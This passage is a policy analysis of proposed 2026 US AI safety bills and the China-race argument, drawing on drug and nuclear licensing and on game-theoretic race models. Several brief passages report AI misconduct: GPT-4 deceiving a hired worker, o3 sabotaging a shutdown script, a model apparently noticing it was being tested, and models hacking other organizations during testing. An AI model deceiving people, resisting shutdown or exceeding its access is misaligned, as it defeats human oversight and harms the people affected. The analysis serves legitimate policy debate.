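The talks seemed close to success in early September. Gold reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). By the next day the disagreements were public, and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had posted her concerns online (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026).

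One dispute was over who should run the safety tests. According to Stan, Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. According to Crowell & Moring, Cantwell's framework would require developers to report loss of control over AI agents, dangerous hacking abilities, failed safeguards and unsafe self-improvement by AI systems.

The senators also ran short of time. Cruz had canceled a committee session on the bill before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. By 29 September, he and Klobuchar said the committee wouldn't act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). He said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

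The election has since made a quick deal less attractive to Democrats, who can expect better terms once they control the committee in January. But they haven't agreed on how to organize their work on AI. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer hasn't said whether he supports one, according to Lau and colleagues. In the House, some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel because it would reduce their power.

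None of the narrow bills appears to have reached a committee vote by early December. In September the FRONTIER Act was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and had also been referred to the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The bill will lapse on 3 January, and its sponsors will then have to decide whether to reintroduce it together or offer competing versions.

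## Should the government approve or forbid models before release?

The FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model unless an official finds an imminent catastrophic risk. Four other proposals would involve the government before every release. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia would make developers hand over their models early for testing. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would make release depend on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA). Representative Ro Khanna would require a federal license, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the most capable systems.

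### Warner's 45 days

Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, thinks talk of human extinction is "over the top". He worries more about swarms of AI agents taking over a bank, a water system or a hospital, according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*. He complained that much of the bill Ted Cruz was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune dealt with reports made after an incident, and said, "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back."

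His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board and require developers to give access to a model 45 days before release. An earlier Warner bill, from July, would give the NSA only 21 days. That bill sets a minimum fine of $100,000 for each day a developer keeps an undisclosed model on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). At the minimum rate, a year of violations would cost $36.5 million, which a large developer could afford.

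The July bill defines a frontier model by its abilities instead of the computing used to train it. The text from Senator Warner's office (2026) covers any model that is very good, or that someone could modify to be very good, at tasks that seriously threaten national security or public health. This definition would cover a small but dangerous model, but a developer might not know whether the law applied until it had finished testing the model.

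Requiring developers to give officials early access to a model is weaker than requiring official approval, because early access lets officials prepare for new kinds of attack but doesn't let them stop the release.

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the 45-day bill by unanimous consent. Cruz objected, which blocked the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Cruz's alternative was his own unfinished bill, which he had described as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", according to Gold. But Everett and Gold reported the same day that talks on that bill had stalled, so the Senate left to campaign without passing either bill.

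Warner has also suggested requiring companies to meet safety standards to get tax breaks such as bonus depreciation, which lets them deduct the cost of new equipment sooner. AI companies spend so much on chips that losing this tax break could cost them more than the fines in his July bill.

### Review by the National Security Agency

Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

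The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. According to MeriTalk, a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules, including those on which models the law covers.

When Gottheimer announced the bill, he said, "This isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation," according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Josh Hawley, a Republican, had already proposed mandatory testing in a 2025 bill. It would have had the Department of Energy test advanced systems and fined developers at least $1 million a day for refusing, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

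### Licenses and bans

In late September, Khanna, a California Democrat, summarized his planned Human Control Over AI Act for CNBC. Under the bill, a new federal agency would license both the training and the deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. Developers would need extensive liability insurance before release. The bill would also ban models that improve themselves, or change their own goals or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and the agency approves. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorized system would face criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).

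Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, would go further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause work on other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit a plan before starting work on a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

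People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face a "corporate death penalty", in which the government would force it to dissolve (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose each proposal is already law, and a developer finishes a model on 15 January 2027. The model is much better at hacking than any before it. The developer gives the government access that day and wants to release the model as soon as possible.

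| Proposal | Who could say no | On what evidence | When the developer could release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner | Nobody, under the access duty alone | Government tests | 1 March 2027 |
| Gottheimer–Lawler | The NSA, by recommending changes | Its own tests and the developer's records | After 14 February, or after 16 March if the NSA extends its review |
| Khanna | A new licensing agency | Audits, and reports from auditors inside the company | Once it had a license, with no fixed date |
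| Sanders–Casar | The Department of Artificial Intelligence | The developer's plan and the department's review | After the department had written its rules and approved the model, or never if it was superintelligence |

Under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, the NSA might report on 14 February that the model can break into power plants' control systems, and recommend that the developer block requests to do so. If the fix took two weeks, the developer could release the model on 28 February.

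If the developer thought the NSA was wrong, it would probably have to sue under the general law on federal agencies, unless Congress wrote a special appeal into the bill. The government might argue that a recommendation isn't a decision that anyone can challenge. The developer could respond by citing *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), in which the Supreme Court let ranchers challenge a wildlife agency's formally advisory opinion because it had binding consequences in practice. The developer would have more trouble contesting the evidence, since a court can examine classified material without showing it to the other side. The case could also easily last longer than the review.

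Under the Khanna and Sanders–Casar proposals, the developer would have needed the government's permission long before January, because both proposals also cover training or development. A new agency can take years to write its rules. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau issued its main mortgage-lending rule two and a half years later, in January 2013. If the Sanders–Casar bill became law on 15 January 2027 and the new department worked at that pace, the pause would last until the middle of 2029.

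### Would the ban cover today's models?

Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence seems to have changed in September. On 3 September, their *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. When they unveiled the bill on 23 September, the definition required a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

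The difference could decide whether some current models are legal. OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced his plan. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning across most kinds of work. If Astra met that standard, the first definition would have banned it on launch day. Under the second, OpenAI could argue that Astra equaled people but didn't exceed them.

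The second definition still leaves a court to decide which humans to compare the model with. A frontier model writes better code than the average adult and answers questions about law, medicine and chemistry more accurately, but it may still do worse than the best specialist in each field. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the test as superiority "in most domains", so a court would also have to decide how to count domains. These ambiguities are serious flaws in a law with 20-year prison terms, because the Constitution requires a criminal statute to state clearly what it forbids.

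The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. No current model has shown this ability, but a laboratory could not test for it directly without risking the disaster the law is meant to prevent.

The bill's ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" may affect current models more. According to Roll Call, these include a model's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. In a 2023 test, OpenAI's GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment so that a worker it had hired online would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. In 2025 Palisade Research, one of the groups Khanna consulted, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Read literally, a ban on the ability to deceive would probably cover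 every frontier model.

Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and the new department could set a minimum level for each ability. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, but developers don't yet know how to remove a model's ability to deceive without damaging the rest of it. A definition based on particular tasks and scores would be much easier to enforce.

Some employees of AI companies support the ban anyway. The Los Angeles Times quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks the most likely result of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". If he is right, a badly drafted ban might be better than none. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

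### The case for deciding before release

The main reason to review a model before release is that officials can't undo some harms afterward. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take back the copies people have downloaded. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but that won't help the victims of a biological attack the model has already made possible.

A developer also has a conflict of interest. OpenAI stood to earn a great deal from releasing Astra when it decided that its safeguards were good enough. Casar told reporters that letting companies set their own level of risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Warner compares AI to cars and aircraft, which nobody would use without some outside safety review.

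External auditors could reduce the conflict of interest, but they usually don't know what the government knows. The NSA knows of flaws that the software's owners haven't discovered, and government weapons scientists can tell whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is correct. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, according to MeriTalk.

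Voluntary testing can already give developers access to what the government knows, so classified expertise alone doesn't justify a veto. Mandatory review matters most when a developer declines testing or ignores what the testers find.

### Staff, tests and politics

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than developers to understand the technology, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. That is true but has little bearing on whether the government should approve models before release, because the government can hire experts to evaluate them, as it does to inspect aircraft.

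The government may struggle to hire enough experts to review models, since AI companies pay far more. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that without federal workers to enforce it, an AI law is "just words on paper". He was discussing a narrower bill, but the problem would be worse for an agency that had to approve every model. The NSA has many hacking specialists but would need help from other agencies on biology. Congress could charge developers for reviews, as it does with drug companies. There are also few enough frontier models that a small expert staff could handle them.

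Better staff wouldn't make the tests reliable. A tester may fail to find a dangerous ability that users later discover with better instructions or tools. Models can also behave differently during tests. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Passing a government test would therefore be weak evidence that a model is safe, and the public might trust the result too much.

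But a model failing a safety test can be very strong evidence of a danger. If NSA staff use a model to break into a copy of a power plant's control system, the model has that ability, even if they missed other dangers. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill suits this kind of evidence because the NSA would look for particular abilities and recommend fixes, without having to certify that the model was safe in general.

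Officials could also misuse a veto. An administration could delay the models of a company that criticized it, or demand that a model give more flattering answers about the president. This is a realistic worry because the Pentagon banned Anthropic over the company's limits on military use.

Supporters of a statute reply that officials are already restricting models without clear rules. In August, after the government intervened against Anthropic and OpenAI, five Democratic senators, including Warner, complained of a "black-box" process. They wanted a public process based on a statute, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. A statute would solve this problem only if it limited the grounds for refusal, required written reasons and gave the developer a quick appeal. A vague licensing law could make the problem worse by giving every future administration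 a veto that is harder to challenge than June's improvised export controls.

### Harm before release

A review before release would have done little to prevent the break-ins of 2026, most of which happened during testing. Besides the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company after a configuration mistake gave it internet access, according to MeriTalk. A longer review could add to the danger, because the developer would keep a powerful model inside the company for longer and might use it for its own research.

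Khanna's proposal deals with this problem most directly. His agency would license training, set standards for test environments, and have auditors on site during the work. Sanders and Casar would have their department monitor models throughout development. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill could cover internal use only if the Commerce Department's rules treated it as deployment.

### What drug approval teaches

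Officials who approve products can err by approving something dangerous or by blocking something safe. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A moderate review blocks 8 of the dangerous models and 9 safe ones. A strict review blocks all 10 dangerous models but also 30 safe ones.

If releasing a dangerous model costs society an average of $10 billion and blocking a safe one costs $2 billion, the moderate review's errors cost $38 billion, the strict review's cost $60 billion, and having no review costs $100 billion. But if a dangerous model costs $50 billion on average, the moderate review's errors cost $118 billion and the strict review becomes the better choice. People who disagree about approval often disagree about how much damage a dangerous model would do, which no one can measure in advance.

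Some senior officials in the Trump administration considered requiring licenses for frontier models, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires approval for drugs, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The FDA has erred both by approving a harmful drug and by delaying useful ones. It approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. An FDA scientist and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused at least 88,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In the 1980s, AIDS patients protested that people were dying while the agency studied promising drugs, and in 1992 it created a faster route to approval.

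Officials usually have more reason to fear approving a harmful product than delaying a good one. Victims of a bad drug can testify before Congress, but patients who die waiting for a good one often never learn that earlier approval would have saved them. Officials reviewing AI models would feel the same pressure to withhold approval.

The Gottheimer–Lawler bill counters that pressure by letting a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline. American drug law once had a similar rule, which allowed a new drug to go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. When a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in September 1960, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each finding restarted the 60 days. By late 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected more than 10,000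 children worldwide. Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962. The bill would give the NSA only one extension, so a reviewer with doubts like Kelsey's might run out of time.

Deadlines can also lead officials to approve products too quickly. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the finding.

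Thalidomide also harmed some American children before it was approved, because the company had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed trials. Congress responded by tightening control over drug trials as well as sales. An AI law that covered only release would have the same gap that Congress closed in 1962.

Drug approval is a poor model for AI in other ways. A pill's chemistry stays the same after approval, but a model's abilities grow when users connect it to new tools or train it further. Drug companies can count side effects by testing a pill on thousands of volunteers, but no one can run a similar trial to measure how often a model would cause a catastrophe. Most of a drug's harm also falls on people who chose to take it, while an AI-enabled attack could hurt people who never used the model. This last difference is a reason for more caution with AI.

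Review delays also matter more for AI models than for drugs. The FDA usually takes about ten months to review a new drug, which may then stay on sale for decades. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after the first Astra model, so a 60-day review would take up most of the time a model spends as the company's best. But the developer could train the next model during the review. Customers would then get each model two months late, though not necessarily fewer models.

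### What nuclear licensing teaches

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has made both errors too. It licensed the reactor that partly melted down at Three Mile Island about 13 months before the accident. The company NuScale spent about $500 million on an application for approval of a small reactor design, submitted it at the end of 2016, and waited until January 2023 for final certification. If such a reactor is safe, delaying it also harms people, because utilities burn more coal and gas in the meantime.

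A six-year review would make no sense for a frontier model, which developers replace within months. A license for a model would also rest on much weaker evidence than a license for a reactor. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often pumps and valves fail and use those figures to calculate the chance of a meltdown, but AI researchers have no comparable method.

But besides issuing licenses, the commission stations inspectors full-time at every operating nuclear plant, where they can watch repairs, read logs and question staff. Khanna's embedded auditors would have a similar job. They could notice that a test environment had an open connection to the internet, even if no one could predict what the model inside it would do.

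## What is the China argument, and does its logic hold?

An American license or ban would not bind developers in China. Opponents of strict rules argue that the United States would therefore lose out by holding back while a rival still built the same dangerous technology.

### The argument in its supporters' words

President Trump gave the shortest version of the argument in September 2026, when he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He also said that winning would help the country deal with AI's risks. Jay Clayton made the same point more fully in an interview quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026): "Not being first increases the identified, and unidentified, risks, particularly from our adversaries."

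David Sacks had added another step to the argument in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a surprisingly strong model. He wrote that Biden's executive order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and answered, "Obviously not."

The strongest form of the China argument is that holding back a dangerous AI model would make Americans less safe if China didn't hold back too. Suppose a model can find serious flaws in the software that runs power grids. The country that gets it first can repair its own grid before anyone attacks, and can threaten other countries' grids. If the United States delays such a model and China doesn't, Americans will face the danger anyway, with weaker defenses and no control over the model.

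Most people who make this argument oppose a halt or slowdown, not every safety rule. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its "edge to China" under a moratorium, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), but he also accepted the need for "some guardrails, some safety measures". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* reports that Vice President JD Vance wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, called for guardrails that protect children, workers and national security while making sure China doesn't win, according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026).

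Politicians also use competition with China as a reason to legislate. In 2024 House Majority Leader Steve Scalise opposed the Senate's plans for AI regulation, asking, "Why would we want to cede ground to a country like China?" (Fox News' *'No consensus'*). By March 2026 he and other House leaders wanted Congress to pass a national AI framework to "beat China in the global AI race" (EIN Presswire's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*). The White House proposal they praised would have overridden state laws.

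Johnson and Sacks both say that companies are free to slow down voluntarily. But a six-month delay gives China the same six months whether Congress or a chief executive causes it. They could reply that a company can end its pause as soon as China catches up, while Congress might take years to repeal a law. That is a good reason to give the law an expiry date, though a weaker one for not passing it at all.

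### Five premises

To work as an objection to a particular rule, the argument needs all of these premises:

1. Leading in AI brings a decisive advantage.
2. The American lead is small enough to lose.
3. The rule would slow American developers materially.
4. China would not slow down in turn.
5. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rule would prevent.

The first four are factual claims, although nobody can yet test whether the advantage would be decisive. The last is partly a value judgement. Two people could agree on the chance of every outcome and still disagree about the rule if only one of them thinks Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

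Some of the premises are hard to reconcile. Trump says the United States leads China and is "the most sophisticated country in the world", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. But the larger the lead, the longer the country can delay without losing it. If the lead is only a few months, there is less room for delay, but being first is then decisive only if the leader can do something irreversible in those months.

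Being first may also matter less than it seems. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that a company entering a market second can benefit from the leader's research and learn from its experience. It also notes that AI development may be a perpetual race with no finish line, so a country that fell behind one year could recover the next. The paper is about companies, though, and a country that fell behind in a war might not be able to catch up.

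### What is the lead for?

People who want the United States to stay ahead have at least four different reasons, and each counts against different rules.

The military reason is that better AI could help a country find its enemies' software flaws, plan operations and design weapons. Clayton had this in mind when he called the technology "a national security issue" on CNBC, as quoted in Asianet Newsable. This is a strong objection to a ban on training advanced models, but a much weaker one to a review before public release, because the government would have the model during the review and could start using it to protect its own systems. Banks and hospitals might still have to wait to use it to protect theirs.

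The economic reason is that the leading country's companies will sell AI to the rest of the world. In November 2026 two senior House Republicans warned Trump that China's growing dominance threatened American economic security and urged him to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Long release delays would hurt sales. But customers who choose Chinese models for their low price won't necessarily switch to a more advanced American one, and most of the proposed duties would fall on companies that spend billions of dollars.

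Another concern is whose values the technology will spread. Sam Altman argued in The Washington Post in 2024 that either democracies or authoritarian governments would shape AI's future. In 2025 the Commerce Department's AI testing office provided some evidence for this concern when it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. The concern counts most against restricting American open-weight models, because developers abroad who want a free model to build on could use a Chinese one instead.

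Finally, Trump and Clayton argue that the country leading in AI is best placed to manage the risks. That country sees new dangers first and has the best tools to defend against them. But it can also cause them, as American developers did when their models broke into other organizations in 2026. A lead makes the world safer only if the leading country uses it to take precautions, so this version of the argument counts against a long halt but can support audits and incident reports.

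| Rule | What it could slow down | Reasons for leading that count most against it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Almost nothing, apart from some staff time after an incident | None |
| Yearly audits | A release, if the auditor finds a fault that the company has to fix | Economic, but only weakly |
| Review of 30 to 60 days before release | Public sale, but not training or government use | Economic, and values if the rule covers open-weight models |
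| License to train | Training itself, while the agency decides | All four, especially military |
| Ban on the most capable systems | Training, for as long as the ban lasts | All four |

A politician who cites competition with China to oppose a duty to report break-ins would have to explain how filing a report within 72 hours would slow American AI developers down.

### A race in which safety costs speed

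Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a mathematical model to show why competitors might take risks that none of them wants. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team whose skill minus safety is highest wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working properly and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

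In the model, a team scores 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team scores 1 minus its "enmity" toward that rival. At enmity 0, the team doesn't care which of them succeeds, and at enmity 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the China argument, enmity represents the value judgement about how bad it would be for China to win.

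Suppose two teams have enmity 1 and skill levels between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own skill or its rival's. Both start with safety at 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 1 percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins is now slightly more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams cut their safety.

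The two teams keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5, where the gain and the cost are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected score is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed completely safe.

Lower enmity changes the result. At enmity 0.5, a team gains half as much by beating its rival. Even at full safety, a team that cut safety by 0.01 would gain 0.005 and lose 0.005, so neither team has a reason to do it, and the chance of disaster is zero.

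When the teams don't know anyone's skill, the general formula is:

safety = range of skill ÷ (enmity × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1

With five teams at enmity 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the range of skill doubles to 2, skill matters more than cutting corners, and two teams at enmity 1 choose full safety.

The race is safest when the teams know nobody's skill, as the table shows for two teams and a skill range of 1:

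| | Teams know nobody's skill | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1 | 50% chance of disaster | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that learns it has little skill takes more risks to make up for it. When both teams know each other's skill, the leader chooses more safety the further ahead it is. At enmity 1, a leader ahead by 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6, while one ahead by 0.2 chooses 0.2. This supports Clayton's view that a comfortable lead can make the country safer, but only because the leader in the model uses its whole lead for safety. A government that rejected every precaution as a threat to its lead would lose that benefit.

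### If only the American team has to be careful

Armstrong and colleagues didn't consider a law that binds only one team, but their assumptions make it possible to calculate its effect. The table assumes two teams with an enmity of 1 and a skill range of 1, where neither team knows its own skill or the other's.

| Case | American safety | Chinese safety | Safe American win | Safe Chinese win | Disaster |
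|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Modest American law, no Chinese response | 0.6 | 0.5 | 24% | 30% | 46% |
| Strict American law, no Chinese response | 1 | 0.5 | 13% | 44% | 44% |
| Strict American law, China responds | 1 | 0.82 | 33% | 54% | 12% |

The China argument is strong against a strict law if China doesn't respond. In that case, the law halves the chance of a safe American win and lowers the chance of disaster by only 6 percentage points, because the less careful team usually wins under the law.

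A modest law reduces the chance of a safe American win by about 1 percentage point and the chance of disaster by 4. The loss to the American team is small because it was already close to the point where a little more safety would hurt it as much as it helped.

In the last row, the Chinese team chooses the safety level that gives it the best expected score. It becomes more careful because the American team is so careful that the Chinese team will probably win anyway, and it doesn't want to ruin the win with a disaster. The American team also does better than it would with no law.

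These percentages come from invented numbers, so they aren't forecasts. The model also assumes a single finish line and treats each country as one team, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google race one another as well as China. A federal statute could ease the race among them whatever China did, because it would bind all American developers at once.

### When each side prefers caution if the other is cautious

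In the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to delay a model, each did better by going ahead, whatever the other did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum write in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that supporters of racing see the contest between countries this way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree with that view, partly because racing makes the rival more likely to race too.

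The Cold War offers a possible example. In the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead, but Kennedy had already sped up American missile programs. The Soviet Union then built hundreds of missiles, although historians disagree about how much of this buildup was a response to the American one.

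The alternative to a prisoner's dilemma is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, but can each catch a rabbit alone. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* gives these scores for a player in such a game:

| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Player is cautious | 3 | 0 |
| Player races | 2 | 1 |

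A player should still race if its rival races, but it now does better by being cautious if its rival is cautious, so its decision depends on how much it trusts its rival to be cautious. If it puts the chance of that at 60%, it expects a payoff of 1.8 from caution and 1.6 from racing. At 40%, it expects 1.2 from caution and 1.4 from racing.

Askell and colleagues describe five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate: the companies trust each other, both gain a lot from cooperating, both lose a lot if neither cooperates, neither loses much by cooperating alone, and neither gains much by cheating.

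The United States and China don't trust each other much, but they would both suffer if AI systems escaped human control. The risk of regulating alone also depends on the kind of rule. The United States would lose little if it required audits and China didn't, but it could lose its lead if it banned advanced training and China didn't.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that the same race can change from one game into the other as the danger grows. In its model, two companies can each stop developing at any time but can't restart. The risk of a disaster that wipes out both companies' profits rises as the leader gets further. If another month of work would raise a company's profits by 3% and bring a 1% risk of disaster, the company keeps going whatever its rival does. If the work would raise profits by 1% and bring a 3% risk, the company prefers to stop, but only if its rival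 stops too.

Some leaders of AI companies already say they are in that position. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

Fudenberg and Koh find that two companies will stop in time if each can immediately see the other stop and both know that the other is rational. The companies may race until disaster strikes if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, and they always do if they trust each other too little. Fudenberg and Koh wrote mainly about companies but suggest that their model may also apply to the United States and China.

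Their result is compatible with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that a race is safest when the teams know nothing about each other's skill, because the two models are about different information. Learning that a rival is close behind encourages a team to cut corners, while seeing that the rival has stopped makes it safer for the team to stop too. An agreement between countries might therefore work best if inspectors could confirm that a project had paused without revealing how advanced it was.

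People seem to behave much as these models predict. In an experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Both their opponent's behavior and the fear of falling behind made them more likely to choose the riskier kind. Participants in a game have far less at stake than governments, so the experiment is only suggestive, but a politician who keeps warning that China is about to overtake the United States may be encouraging the recklessness that makes a race dangerous.

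### Could safety rules help the United States compete?

Some supporters of regulation argue that safety rules would strengthen national security. They have a good case for rules against theft, because a thief who copies an American model's weights immediately gets the benefit of years of work.

Suppose the American lead is eight months and there is a 20% chance that China steals the best model and eliminates that lead. The expected lead is 6.4 months. Now suppose a security law delays American developers by a month but cuts the chance of theft to 5%. The expected lead rises to about 6.7 months despite the delay. The law would not be worthwhile on these grounds if companies would have protected their models just as well without it. It could even make theft more likely if it gave sensitive details to auditors or agencies with poor security.

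Rules could also make it harder for foreign governments and criminals to use American models. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people in China, Russia, Iran and elsewhere had used Claude for hacking, surveillance and other harmful purposes, and Google reported similar attempts with Gemini, according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026). A law could require developers to check who is using their most dangerous features. Some attackers would switch to Chinese open-weight models, but they would be worse off as long as American models were better.

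The same article compares the United States to a speedboat towing a water-skier. Chinese developers learn partly by training on the output of American models, so on this view an American slowdown would slow them too. The comparison works only to the extent that China depends on copying, since Chinese developers who can make progress on their own could overtake American ones.

Supporters of regulation also argue that it would make people trust AI. A safety law could help developers sell to banks, hospitals and foreign governments, which may prefer a model that an independent auditor has examined. But it would do little about common complaints against data centers, such as higher electricity bills.

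### Does anyone win a race to an uncontrolled system?

The China argument is weaker if nobody might be able to control the technology that the two countries are racing to build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race to be first would leave less time to work out how to control such a system, and would take money and people away from safety research. A race would also encourage secrecy, which would make dangers harder for outsiders to notice. If the United States won and then lost control of the system, Americans would have gained nothing by beating China.

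Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who resigned over these risks, wants both countries to slow down together. Otherwise, he warned, a race with China could be "equally dangerous", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

The best reply from supporters of racing is that China might build the system anyway, so it would be better for a careful American developer to build it first, with enough time left to make it safe. This argument is serious, but it assumes that the American developer would be careful, and the pressure of the race is a reason to doubt that. It better supports gaining time by protecting models from theft and restricting exports of advanced chips, then requiring American developers to use some of that time on safety.

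People who think loss of control is very unlikely will not find this persuasive. Trump, for example, said in September that robots were not going to take over the world. People with this view weigh losing to China against preventing smaller accidents, so they will accept much less delay.

### What the public would choose

Polls can show how Americans weigh safety against speed, but not whether the China argument's factual premises are true. The poll question closest to that argument comes from the AI Policy Institute, a group that supports AI regulation. In June 2024, the institute asked voters to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of Democrats and the same share of Republicans chose the careful approach.

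The question's wording favored the careful option, because that option also included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which many people who worry about China would want too. A fairer question would have included the possibility that the careful approach might let China get ahead.

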